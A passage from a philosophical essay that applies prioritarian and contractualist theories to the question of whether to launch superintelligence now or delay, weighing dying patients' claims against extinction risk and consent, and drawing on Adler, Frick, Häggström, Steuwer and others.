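Adler gives a case in which ex ante and ex post prioritarianism conflict. Under one policy, a coin toss decides which of two people ends up at a well-being level of 25 and which at 81. Under the other, both get 50 for certain. The coin toss is better ex ante because it gives each person an expected level of 53. The certain 50 is better ex post if we give priority to the worse off by adding up the square roots of final well-being levels, since √50 + √50 is about 14.1, while √25 + √81 is 14 however the coin lands.

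Prioritarians face a problem whether they judge policies ex post or ex ante. Judging ex post sometimes leads them to choose a policy that gives everyone worse prospects, while judging ex ante sometimes leads them to choose one that is certain to produce a worse outcome by their own scoring. Adler finds the second problem more serious, though he accepts that others may disagree.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) defend a similar position in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* They discuss choices, including an American decision about mammograms, where one option slightly lowers everyone's expected value but greatly improves the outcome for those who end up worst off. They argue that if you would choose the same option once you knew the outcome, whatever it was, you should choose it before you know.

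Judging ex ante and judging ex post give very different limits on risk in Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching, where success means 1,400 years of life and no launch means 40. If everyone's prospects are the same, the highest acceptable risk remains 97% for a prioritarian who judges ex ante. For one who judges ex post with the square root, launching at risk x is better only if (1 − x)√1,400 exceeds √40, so the limit is about 83%. At a risk of 90%, launching would raise everyone's expected remaining life from 40 years to 140, but a prioritarian who judged ex post would still refuse.

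Many people would refuse too, but the argument from full information doesn't explain why. Someone with full information would want the launch to go ahead if it was going to succeed, but not if it was going to fail. In Adler's coin toss, by contrast, the certain 50 is better whichever way the coin lands.

### The scores for the hundred people

The table shows the average score per person in the hundred-person example, using the square root. Each cell gives the score for launching now, then the score for waiting. In the rows for whole lives, the ninety are aged 35.

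| What counts as well-being | Ex ante (now / wait) | Ex post (now / wait) |
|---|---|---|
| Years left | 7.35 / 7.26 | 6.97 / 7.19 |
| Whole life, the ten aged 80 | 9.65 / 9.80 | 9.58 / 9.77 |
| Whole life, the ten aged 5 | 9.26 / 9.16 | 9.18 / 9.13 |

In the first row, launching now gives everyone 54 expected years, for a score of √54, or 7.35. Waiting gives a tenth of them 2 expected years and the rest 62.6, for an average score of 7.26. So priority to the worse off favours speed, as Bostrom expected, even though waiting gives more expected years in total.

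Judging ex post reverses the ranking again, in favour of waiting. The score for an immediate launch falls to 0.9 × √60, or 6.97, because a 10% chance of having no years left lowers everyone's score. The score for waiting falls much less, from 7.26 to 7.19. The ten are certain to die in two years, so their score is the same whether f is applied before or after averaging, and the ninety have only a 4% chance of dying early.

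If priority applies to whole lives, the results depend on the age of the ten. Judged ex ante, waiting raises the combined score of the ninety by about 40 points. If the ten are 80, waiting lowers their combined score by about 25 points, because speed would raise each one's expected lifespan from 82 years to 134, and the square root rises fairly slowly at that level. If they are five, waiting lowers it by about 50 points, because speed would raise the expected lifespan from 7 years to 59. Waiting therefore gives the higher total if the ten are older than about 18, and speed does if they are younger. Judged ex post, the threshold is about ten, since a failed launch would also cut short the lives of the 35-year-olds.

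Nearly all the people who die during a delay would be older than that. If one of the ten were five years old and the other nine were 80, comparing whole lives would favour waiting, both ex ante and ex post. Young children's actual share of deaths is close to one in ten.

The results also depend on how many people are ill. If eight or fewer of the hundred were ill, waiting would score higher in every cell of the table. This assumes success brings only 60 more years. If it brought 1,400, and four of the hundred were ill, as the world's actual death rate implies, adding up everyone's years would still favour waiting, but counting years left ex ante would narrowly favour launching, by 35.5 to 35.3. Priority for the worse off would then change the answer in the way Bostrom says.

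### When everyone shares the same fate

In *Equality versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that both kinds of prioritarian overlook whether people's interests conflict. They change Nagel's example so that the parent has only one child, who has an even chance of becoming disabled. In the suburb her well-being will be 70 if she is healthy and 30 if she is disabled. In the city it will be 60 or 39. Her expected well-being is higher in the suburb, at 50 against 49.5, but a prioritarian who judges ex post using the square root of well-being picks the city. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this is a mistake, because only the child's interests are at stake and the parent could justify the suburb to her however things turned out.

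They then imagine two children. If exactly one of them will become disabled, moving to the suburb would help the luckier child at the expense of the other, so the parent should choose the city. If both or neither will become disabled, there is no such conflict, and the suburb is the better choice. A prioritarian can't distinguish these two cases, because each child faces the same odds in both.

Launching superintelligence immediately is like the case where the children share the same fate. It either kills everyone or saves everyone, so nobody benefits from a failure that kills someone else. But waiting creates a conflict between the ten, who die, and the ninety, most of whom live for decades.

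Otsuka and Voorhoeve prefer a rule that takes account of this. For each possible outcome, it finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages those levels over the outcomes. With the square root and years left, launching now comes to 54 years and waiting to about 52.7, so the first row of the table no longer gives an ex post case for waiting. When applied to whole lives, the rule gives the same results as the rest of the table, favouring waiting if the ten are 80 and launching if they are five. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would also count inequality in people's prospects, which in the first row is a further reason against waiting.

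Unlike Bostrom's go/no-go model, their rule can also explain why killing 97% of humanity for certain seems so much worse than taking a 97% chance of killing everyone. If the survivors live for 1,400 years, the rule values the gamble at 42 years per person but the certain killing at only about 1.3, because its outcome is so unequal. A prioritarian would give the two the same score if the victims were chosen at random, whether judging ex ante or ex post. However, the rule also ranks the gamble slightly above never launching, which gives everyone 40 years, so anyone who finds a 97% risk of extinction unacceptable will need a different reason to reject it.

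### Before and after the diagnosis

Another problem with judging ex ante is that the answer can change when people learn who is ill. Suppose the hundred decide before the doctors diagnose anyone, when each person has a one in ten chance of being ill. Each person's prospects are then the same as the group's average, which is better with waiting, so a prioritarian who judges ex ante will want to wait. Once the doctors have identified the ten, the same prioritarian, counting years left, will want to launch.

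This is a version of an objection in Gustafsson (2021), *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*. Someone who always judges by current prospects will launch after the diagnosis, whoever turns out to be ill. Before the diagnosis, this gives each of the hundred people about two and a half fewer expected years than a plan to wait and stick to it. Gustafsson proves that any function that gives priority to the worse off can lead to this kind of result. Continuing to judge by the prospects people had at some earlier moment would avoid it, but he argues that any choice of moment looks arbitrary.

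The problem matters because most of the people who would die during a delay of a few years don't yet know it. A patient with a terminal diagnosis is in the position of the ten. A healthy woman of 60 who will have a fatal stroke in four years has, for now, much the same prospects as other women her age. If the four people in the last version of the example were unknown in advance, each of the hundred would have a 4% chance of being among them, and waiting would be better ex ante, by about 36.0 to 35.5, even with 1,400 years at stake.

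## The dying patient's complaint against delay

Most prioritarians give extra weight to a dying patient's years but still add them to everyone else's, so the interests of enough healthy people can always outweigh his. Contractualists compare people one at a time, which gives the patient a much stronger argument against slowing AI.

### Why contractualists don't add people up

To apply Scanlon's test to slowing AI, a contractualist looks for a principle that would permit it, such as "delay a dangerous technology if that makes most people safer", and asks whether anyone affected could reasonably reject that principle. For Scanlon, as Rethink Priorities explains, an act is wrong because nobody can justify it to its victims. A utilitarian might agree that nobody can justify a wrong act to its victims, but would say that its bad results are what make it wrong.

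People can reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as its effect on their own well-being or status. Five people can't combine their reasons into one stronger reason. Even if a principle would lead to the patient's death, he can't reasonably reject it when every alternative would burden someone else more.

The test concerns the complaints people could reasonably make, whether or not they would make them. Bostrom remarks that an old person with a beloved grandchild may want a slower timeline than self-interest alone would suggest. Such a patient might accept a delay, but his consent does not justify the delay to another patient who objects.

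Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis on toothache to explain why anyone would compare people one at a time. If two people in a room have equally bad toothaches, nobody in the room suffers twice that pain. Similarly, if a policy gave a billion people an extra week of life each, the total would be about 19 million years, but nobody would gain more than a week. A contractualist who has to justify the policy to a dying man can point only to the week that each person gains.

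Numbers can still matter when the individual complaints are equally strong. Scanlon argues that if we can save either one person or two others, we should save the two, because otherwise we would be acting as if the second of them weren't there.

### Fifty-two years against 8.6

Nobody knows whether an early launch would cure the patient or kill him, so a contractualist has to decide how risk affects the strength of a person's complaint. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) proposed measuring that strength ex ante, by the difference a policy makes to the person's expected well-being.

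In Frick's main example, a million children have a deadly virus. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of a full recovery and a 0.1% chance of dying. Suppose life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 on a scale where full health is 10 and death is 0. The first vaccine is then worth 8 to each child, and the second is worth 9.99. Whichever child we considered, someone who cared only about her would choose the second. About a thousand children would die if we used it, but we could tell each family that we did what was best for their child on the evidence we had.

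A third vaccine would cure 999,000 children but do nothing for a thousand others whom doctors can already name. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Frick rejects this vaccine because each of the thousand has the full complaint of someone certain to die.

Scanlon at first judged complaints ex post but, according to Rüger, later changed his position and credited Frick. Suikkanen defends a mixed view that counts both the harms people suffer and the risks they face.

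On Frick's view, the patient has a powerful case. In the hundred-person example, he loses 52 expected years by waiting, while each healthy person gains 8.6. Only 3.6 of those 8.6 years come from the lower risk at launch, and the other five are the years before it. The patient can add that he shares the danger he asks others to bear, since a failed launch would kill him too, and the 52 years already allow for that.

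The number of healthy people makes no difference to a strict contractualist. One patient among eight billion would have the same complaint as each of the ten, and it would still be the strongest. If a successful launch brought 1,400 years of life, as in Bostrom's models, the patient would lose about 1,258 expected years by waiting, while each healthy person would gain about 89. His complaint would then be 14 times as strong as theirs, up from six times.

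Even some people who want faster AI would find this hard to accept. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, calls a one-year delay "clearly worthwhile" if it would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would not delay AI by a decade to cut the risk by one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people would die who might have lived. (At the present rate of about 63 million deaths a year, the total would be nearer 630 million, including some deaths that no medicine could prevent.)

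Barnett adds up gains and losses across people, but a strict contractualist would compare them person by person and reject even the one-year delay. Suppose the delay cut the risk from 20% to 10% and a successful launch brought 60 more years of life. Each healthy person would gain seven expected years, but a patient who would die during that year would lose at least 47 expected years.

The patient has the stronger complaint unless an immediate launch is very dangerous. In the hundred-person example, if waiting five years still brought the risk down to 4%, the two complaints would be equal when the risk of launching now was about 46%. Each healthy person would then gain about 30 expected years by waiting. The patient would lose only about 30, because an immediate launch would be nearly as likely to kill him as to save him.

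### Bednets and extinction

In the Rethink Priorities paper, Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author use the ex ante view to argue for funding bednets before efforts to prevent extinction. They begin with cases like Scanlon's technician, in which one person's grave harm outweighs any number of trivial ones, and then extend the reasoning to probabilities. In their example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people have a 1% chance each. We can remove either Amy's risk or all of theirs. Removing theirs would save two lives on average and removing Amy's only half a life, but Fischer and his co-author think Amy's claim probably takes priority because it is so much stronger than any other person's.

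The last step applies this to charity. A donation for bednets lowers the risk of dying for each person who might receive a net. That reduction is fairly small, but much larger than what anyone usually gets from work to prevent extinction. People often assume that such work might lower the risk of extinction by one part in 10,000, which is worth about two days of life to someone with 60 years left.

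Fischer and his co-author concede that AI could be an exception. If the risk to people alive now is high enough, and we can reduce it enough, even a contractualist should choose preventing extinction over providing bednets. They doubt that most people's views about AI support this conclusion. But the six-percentage-point reduction in the hundred-person example is 600 times one part in 10,000, so anyone who found those figures realistic would have to take the exception seriously.

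The argument also gives the parent in extreme poverty a weaker case against delay than it seems to. It favors bednets because they are so likely to help. Faster AI might help her child, but the help would be indirect and uncertain, and slowing AI would not take away a bednet. She would probably have a much stronger complaint against a charity that moved its money from malaria to AI safety than against a government that slowed AI.

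### The chance that a cure would come in time

The patient's 52 years depend on the example's assumption that a successful launch is certain to cure him. Bostrom expects superintelligence to devise cures for all diseases, but a patient with two years to live would be saved only if scientists found his cure and it reached him in that time.

Suppose the chance that both happen after a successful launch is c. He has 0.9 × (60c + 2(1 − c)) expected years if they launch now, and two if they wait, so he loses 52.2c − 0.2 years by waiting. When c is about 17%, his loss equals the 8.6 years that each healthy person gains. If c is lower, the healthy person has the stronger complaint.

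| Assumption changed in the hundred-person example | Patient's loss from waiting | Healthy person's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 years | 8.6 years |
| 50% chance that the patient gets a cure in time | 26 years | 8.6 years |
| 10% chance that the patient gets a cure in time | 5 years | 8.6 years |
| 46% risk from launching now | 30 years | 30 years |
| A successful launch brings 1,400 years | 1,258 years | 89 years |

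A 17% chance is harder to reach than it may sound because it combines two conditions. If there were a 40% chance that someone would find the cure in time, and then a 40% chance that the patient would get it, the combined chance would be only 16%.

Barnett himself gives a reason to doubt that cures would follow quickly. In a comment on his essay, he points out that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have made MRI scanners widespread, because they depended on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He was arguing that better medical AI would not be enough and that the world needs general-purpose AI to build everything else. Even if he is right, all of that would also have to be built very quickly to help a man with two years to live.

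Someone with ten years to live loses less from a five-year delay than a patient whose only hope is an immediate launch, because she would still have five years in which a cure might arrive. But an immediate launch is also more likely to help her than that patient, since it would leave ten years to find her a cure. The strongest complaints may therefore come from people who would die towards the end of a delay or soon after it, rather than from those closest to death now.

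### One known patient and many unknown victims

Doctors and public health officials face a similar choice between treating those most at risk and reducing a small risk for a whole population. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) argues that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many such cases but may not fit them all.

A commenter on the Rethink Priorities paper described a case where the ex ante view seems to go badly wrong. Two missiles are circling the earth, and we can shoot down only one. The first will certainly kill Bob, who is alone in a field. The second will certainly kill a thousand people in large cities, but nobody knows which thousand. Each city dweller has only a small chance of dying, so on the ex ante view Bob has by far the strongest claim and we should save him. The commenter thought it obvious that we should save the thousand.

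Fischer admitted that this was a bad result, but he didn't think it refuted the view. He wrote that all moral theories have terrible implications in some cases, so he prefers to use several and look for actions that most of them support. He is attracted to this one by the thought that we should protect the people we know to be most vulnerable, even if that leaves the group somewhat worse off.

Francis (2024) makes the problem worse with an example in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. A lottery will pick a trillion people to die from a population of a quintillion, and we can save either them or Ted's left hand. Each of the quintillion has a one-in-a-million chance of dying. If that risk is too small to count against the certain loss of a hand, we should save Ted's hand and let a trillion people die.

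Frick accepts that his view sometimes "goes too far". He would rescue a trapped miner called Jones even if the same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for a hundred other miners, which would save two lives on average. With a thousand other miners, it would save twenty lives on average, and Frick thinks we should let Jones die if the group is large enough. He therefore says contractualism is only part of morality and that we should also consider the effect on people's well-being in general.

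Rüger finds this ad hoc, because defenders of almost any view could rescue it the same way. Francis objects that well-being can't simply be added up either, because enough headaches would then again outweigh a death. A second principle that avoided this problem and still gave the right answer about the miners would already be a good theory of when numbers count, so it isn't clear what Frick's original view would add.

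Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante view makes too much depend on what we know. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which has thin glass. He will either shoot at the thin box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets, though the hostages inside will be slightly disfigured. If we can see that Zeta is in the thin box, any contractualist will spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the thin one. With full health worth 10 and disfigurement worth 9.5, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the thin box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, we should then let someone die to spare 25 people a minor injury.

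A medical diagnosis would affect a decision about AI in the same way that it affects the judgment of an ex ante prioritarian. None of the hundred would have an ex ante complaint against waiting until the doctors had identified the ten. On this view, people who will die during a delay but have not yet been diagnosed have much weaker complaints than patients who already know their diagnosis.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, defends a different kind of priority for known people. In Zameska's example, you must either fire a revolver at someone, with a one in six chance of killing her, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. Zameska would destroy the box, because contractualists owe justification to actual people and the box may be empty. Zameska admits that this reasoning seems to favour destroying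 the box even if it might contain a hundred people. The reasoning doesn't help the patient against his healthy neighbours, because they certainly exist.

The hundred-person example is less extreme than the missiles. Launching now would save nine of the ten patients on average, while waiting would save 5.4 of the other ninety people from a failed launch. Someone who only counted lives would therefore launch now. If only one of the hundred were ill, launching now would save 0.9 lives on average and waiting would save about six, yet the patient's complaint would be just as strong. In a world of 8.2 billion people, a strict contractualist would have to let one patient's complaint outweigh a six-percentage-point reduction in risk that would save about 490 million lives on average.

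Limited aggregation can avoid this if the healthy people's claims are strong enough to be added up against the patient's. Francis argues that a small risk of death should always count against certain death. Suppose we can either save a hundred Texans who are otherwise certain to die, or remove a one in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. He would protect the New Yorkers, since that saves 800 lives on average.

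If the claims of the ninety count in this way, they total 774 expected years against 520 for the ten, which favors waiting. This result depends on the example's generous assumption that people who wait live 60 years after the launch, and so live longer overall. If a successful launch gave everyone 60 years counted from today, whenever it happened, each of the ninety would gain only 3.8 years by waiting. Their claims would then total 342 years, which would favor launching now. If four of the hundred were ill, as the world's actual death rate implies, the totals would favor waiting under either assumption.

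### Is a delay a harm?

Supporters of a delay could also tell the patient that his disease is killing him and that they have only failed to save him. Two people arguing online about AI regulation disagreed about whether this is a good answer. One said that a cancer patient sues the factory whose pollution caused the cancer, not the scientist who retired a year short of discovering a cure or the agency that turned down a grant. The other replied that holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation would harm the patient, and that a government does the same when it forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine.

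One side agreed that forcing a surgeon to stop halfway through an operation harms the patient, but denied that the force makes it a harm, since a surgeon who chooses to walk out harms the patient too. On this view, forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist but not the people the scientist might have cured, because they had no right to the discovery. The other side replied that whether patients had such a right makes no difference to them once they are dead.

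Whether stopping someone from helping counts as harm seems to depend partly on how close the help was. Stopping a surgeon who is about to save a patient relying on her seems more like harm than forcing the retirement of a scientist who might have found a cure for people who may not even be ill yet. A pause in AI development today is more like the scientist's forced retirement, because nobody has discovered the cures it might delay. If superintelligence had already produced a drug and a government kept it from patients, that would be more like stopping the surgeon.

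Who causes the delay also matters. A company that slows its own work, as Amodei wants the industry to do, withholds its own help, but a government that bans the work stops others from helping, which is harder to describe as merely failing to save someone.

But the surgeon in the example endangers nobody except her patient. Suppose her equipment had a 10% chance of blowing up the hospital, and a guard cut the power to stop her. The patient would die, as he would if a gunman had stopped the operation, but few people would say the guard had wronged him in the same way. He could still ask why his almost certain death should count for less than a 10% risk to each of the others.

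The guard could say that an explosion would kill people, whereas cutting the power only lets someone die. Rethink Priorities says that rescuing one person from a serious harm seems harder to justify if the rescue causes minor harms to others than if it fails to prevent them. If the same is true of deaths, a contractualist could give extra weight to complaints against a launch that might kill everyone. In the hundred-person example, though, killing would have to count about six times as heavily as letting die for a healthy person's 8.6 years to match the patient's 52.

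## The complaint against being put at risk without consent

In the hundred-person example, each of the patient's healthy neighbours loses 8.6 expected years if the launch is early. Many people who oppose a race to superintelligence object instead to a few developers risking everyone's lives without asking. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, said that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives", according to a Slate newsletter (Philbrick 2026). If people have a strong claim not to be put at risk in this way, a contractualist has to weigh it against the patient's claim to a cure.

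### The taxi at the lifting bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines that you are in a taxi with two of your closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström, writing when OpenAI was about to release GPT-5, thinks Sam Altman had even more reason to hold back, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new model and far more is at stake. The driver also asked his passengers, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

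The larger stakes don't clearly favour caution, because the possible benefits are larger too. Nobody in the taxi is ill, but if one of your relatives were having a heart attack and arriving five minutes sooner could save her, you might well tell the driver to jump.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, describes a case where the people at risk are strangers who, unlike passengers, can't speak for themselves. Someone is badly injured and needs treatment quickly to avoid a lifetime of pain, so we drive to the hospital faster than usual, which slightly increases the danger to pedestrians. Knutsson thinks this is right, although the pedestrians haven't agreed to it. It would be wrong to drive that way only to give someone a more intense pleasure.

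He also says that imposing a risk is harder to justify if the possible harm is great, if the people exposed haven't consented, if someone else gets the benefit, or if the person who decides is the one who gains. An early launch has most of these features, since the harm could hardly be greater and the developers expect to profit. But the developers would also die if it went wrong, and the people they endanger, unlike the pedestrians, could benefit too. The patient's case is most like the drive to the hospital, but with a 10% risk to the pedestrians.

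### How much risk, and how many times

Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to need anyone's permission. Crossing a street could in principle start a chain of events that ends in a world war, but nobody should stay at home because of it. He uses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter" for the largest risk of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. Aaronson put his own at 2%, partly because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström gives no figure for his own, but he says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double digits in percentage terms.

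A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He doesn't treat this as decisive, because philosophers disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses. The same calculation also supports the case for release. About 8,000 people die of all causes every 70 minutes, so a release that brought forward the end of all disease by even a day would save far more than 8,000 lives. The people exposed to the risk could still complain that they hadn't been asked for their consent.

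A limit of 2% also means little unless it covers everything the developers do. Häggström points out that if it applied separately to each new model from each company, the risks would add up, and after a few dozen releases humanity would be more likely to be extinct than alive. If each release carried a risk of exactly 2%, that would happen at the 35th. To keep the total risk from 35 releases to 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%. Most releases probably carry much less risk than a launch of superintelligence, but each company can still use up part of the limit it shares with its rivals.

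Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He cites the first nuclear test, in 1945, as a precedent. Some physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them investigated and reported that this was very unlikely, but they called further work "highly desirable". By then the test had already gone ahead. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but the people in charge did not know it then, and the good outcome doesn't show that they were entitled to take the chance.

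### A veto or a vote

In medicine, a doctor needs each patient's informed consent. Häggström concludes that the same rule wouldn't work for AI. If all eight billion people had to agree, any one of them could stop the project, and such a rule would have stopped much of the technological progress that made the world richer. But as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued, it is misleading to say that people gave informed consent if they can't opt out. A dying man can agree to take an unapproved drug because he risks only his own life, but launching an AI would also put his neighbours at risk, and he can't consent for them.

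Häggström concludes that developers still need collective consent, given democratically. He would want elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he says we have had no such elections. Developers would need this consent even if superintelligence killed nobody, because it would transform the labour market and most of society.

In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's paper on timing, Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He would settle for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. Häggström calls it paternalism to reply that these people are confused about what they really want, and he doesn't favour paternalism that takes a 95% risk of killing everyone to give them very long lives.

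Häggström foresaw the defence that Bostrom was only exploring the person-affecting view, and thinks Bostrom is still responsible for what he chooses to publish first. Whether or not that defence succeeds, a model of people's interests can't show that those people agreed to be put at risk.

A majority vote would do little for the patient, however. In the hundred-person example, the ninety would outvote the ten and wait. About 1.5% of the world's population will die in the next two years, and they would lose any vote in which everyone else preferred to wait. Contractualists compare complaints one at a time to protect people in that position, so they can't treat a vote as a sufficient answer to the patient. Häggström assumes that developers need permission to launch but that nobody needs permission to hold back, so he didn't ask for a majority in favour of waiting. His assumption is reasonable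 if launching does something to people and waiting only leaves them as they are, which the patient would dispute.

### Sixty-five years against 58

The patient's complaint looks so much stronger than his neighbours' partly because Frick measures complaints ex ante. An ex post contractualist counts people's losses in full, however unlikely those losses were.

Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, gives two reasons for doing this. One comes from an example by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. A hundred labourers are about to work in a field that contains a mine, and one of them is certain to step on it unless you remove it. If you go out in the bad weather to remove it, you will catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. Ex ante, each labourer faces only a 1% chance of the injury, and that risk is a tenth as bad as your certain pneumonia, so you may leave the mine there.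 This seems wrong, because we know that one of them will be badly hurt, and it shouldn't matter that we don't know which one.

The other reason is that a policy can improve everyone's prospects and still be terrible for a few. Suppose a government picked a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments. Almost everyone would benefit from the discoveries, and each person's chance of being picked would be tiny, so nobody would have much of an ex ante complaint. Frick replies that a principle must be justifiable to each person at every stage, including when the doctors experiment on someone who refuses.

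His reply also applies to a delay. Before any diagnosis, all of the hundred would gain by agreeing to wait, but later the ten know they are dying, and someone has to justify the delay to them then. On Frick's test, the earlier agreement isn't enough to justify it.

The complaints in the hundred-person example are much closer in size when judged ex post. If an immediate launch kills a healthy person, she loses up to 65 years, because she could have had five years before a later launch and 60 after it. If the others make a patient wait, he loses up to 58 years, because he dies after two years and could have lived 60.

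| How we measure complaints | Healthy person's complaint against launching now | Patient's complaint against waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, 60 years after success | 8.6 years | 52 years |
| Ex post, 60 years after success | 65 years | 58 years |
| Ex ante, 1,400 years after success | 89 years | 1,258 years |
| Ex post, 1,400 years after success | 1,405 years | 1,398 years |

The longer people would live after a successful launch, the stronger the patient's ex ante complaint is compared with his neighbours'. The ex post comparison hardly changes, because the patient and his neighbours each stand to lose nearly all of the extra time.

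However, the ex post comparison ignores how likely each loss is. The healthy person loses 65 years only if the immediate launch fails, and the patient loses 58 only if it would have succeeded. Ignoring probability also makes safety work look almost pointless. A healthy person killed in the later launch lives five years when she could have lived 60, so she has a complaint of 55 years against waiting. Her complaint would be just as strong if the later risk were 0.4% instead of 4%. A contractualist who wants to say that the delay makes people safer has to take account of probability somewhere.

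### When everyone dies or no one does

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, examines how an ex post contractualist could do that. In one example, a government has to stop a comet carrying a deadly pathogen. One way of stopping it would cause a man in Florida, Bob Johnson, to lose his leg. Another would subject forty million Californians to a giant roulette wheel that kills exactly one of them at random. A third would release a gas with a one in forty million chance of killing all of the Californians.

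The wheel and the gas each kill one person on average, and each Californian faces the same risk from both. The wheel is certain to kill someone, so an ex post contractualist can say that this person's complaint is stronger than Johnson's. The gas will almost certainly kill nobody. Even the worst-off Californian has only a one in forty million chance of dying from it, so Steuwer thinks an ex post contractualist should discount the complaint by that probability and allow the gas. Forbidding it would require adding up millions of tiny complaints, which contractualists refuse to do.

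A launch that kills everyone or no one is like the gas case, except that the risk is far higher. If we discount ex post complaints by their probability, the healthy person's complaint returns to 8.6 years and the patient's to 52. So the ex post view supports the objection to extinction risk much less than it first appears to.

Some ex post contractualists count a complaint in full only when someone is certain to suffer the harm. This version would help the patient even more, since waiting is certain to kill the ten and launching is not certain to kill anyone. Steuwer rejects it because it gives trivial details too much weight. If a coin toss decides which of two people gets hurt, one of them is certain to suffer, but allowing for the remote possibility that the coin lands on its edge removes that certainty.

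Zameska suggests a different kind of discount, which depends on whether anyone exists to have the complaint. Everyone alive at a launch certainly exists, so the comparison would again be 65 years against 58. Zameska presents this as an idea for further work, and it doesn't explain the difference between a 10% and a 4% risk.

Steuwer's own view is ex ante, but he gives full weight to the complaints of people whose fate is already settled, even if nobody knows who they are. In another version of the comet case, the government releases dust that will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. Steuwer considers that person doomed, whereas he considers the roulette wheel's victim only unlucky. He argues that we owe the doomed person a justification even if we don't know her name, because knowing it would make no moral difference.

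A diagnosis matters much less on this view than on Frick's. A woman with an undiscovered tumour that will kill her in three years has the same complaint against a five-year delay as a patient whose tumour has been diagnosed. Someone who will die in a chance accident during the delay has a weaker complaint.

The view is harder to apply to the catastrophe itself. Whether a particular AI would kill everyone may depend entirely on how its developers built it. If so, the outcome is settled before the launch, and the 10% measures only our ignorance. The launch would either kill all hundred people or endanger none of them. In the dust case we know there is a victim but not who it is, whereas here we don't know whether there will be any victims, so we still have to rely on the 10%.

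### Living under a risk

Suikkanen tries to combine the two views by counting the risk as a burden in itself. Suppose Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith's life and the gun doesn't fire. Smith loses no years of life, but he can still complain about what Jones did. If the gun does fire, he has two complaints, one about the risk and a much stronger one about his death. Suikkanen would count both, judging ex post and not discounting the death.

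This complaint comes closest to Coxon's objection, because people who survived a successful launch could still say that the developers had no right to risk their lives. It also explains why a 10% risk is worse than a 4% one, since the complaint is stronger when the risk is higher.

A dying patient might also complain of being abandoned. Suikkanen says that a trapped miner whom others could rescue would have this complaint as well as the complaint about dying, because people in a community assure one another of help in an emergency. But people usually expect others to help with the means they have, and it is much less clear that anyone has promised to build a dangerous technology for the patient's sake.

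Suikkanen doesn't say how strong a complaint about risk is. He argues that some version of his view will fit whatever we think about cases that set one person against many. This protects the view from counterexamples, but it also means we can't use the view to decide whether to launch. If living under a 10% risk of extinction is a serious burden, the healthy people have the stronger complaint. If the burden is minor, they have at most a small advantage, from the difference between 65 years and 58.

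### Killing and letting die

Supporters of faster AI sometimes accuse those who would slow it of "essentially letting people die". *why superintelligence wont cure cancer*, a podcast introduction from the Center for Humane Technology, puts the accusation in those words, then questions whether superintelligence could do what its promoters promise. Even if the accusation is fair, most people think killing is worse than letting die, and a developer whose AI killed everyone would have killed people. The developer would have done so without meaning to, like a driver who hits and kills a pedestrian on the way to the hospital.

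Ex post, the healthy person's complaint is already slightly stronger than the patient's, so any extra weight for killing settles the matter in favour of waiting. Ex ante, to favour waiting, killing would have to count about six times as heavily as letting die, or about 13 times if the extra weight applies only to the 3.6 years that each healthy person gains from a safer launch.

The later launch could also kill people who haven't consented. A rule against imposing deadly risks gives us a reason to make the launch safer, but a rule without exceptions would forbid the later launch too.

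Some people think it is especially bad to let particular people face certain death, even to spare others. Steuwer retells a Second World War story that its original source couldn't confirm. Pilots at a Pacific air base had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. If half of them had flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return, the other half could have stayed on the ground, doubling the chance of survival. The base rejected the plan, and Steuwer thinks this was right because it would have doomed half the pilots. Waiting for a safer launch similarly dooms the ten, while launching now spreads the danger across everyone.

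The commanders would have been killing those pilots, whereas the ten are dying of an illness, but Steuwer doesn't think this explains the difference between the cases. If saboteurs had left some planes short of fuel and the commanders could still call off the mission, letting those pilots fly to their deaths would seem just as bad to him. But calling off the mission wouldn't expose anyone else to a 10% chance of death, whereas launching now would.

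### Ordinary risks

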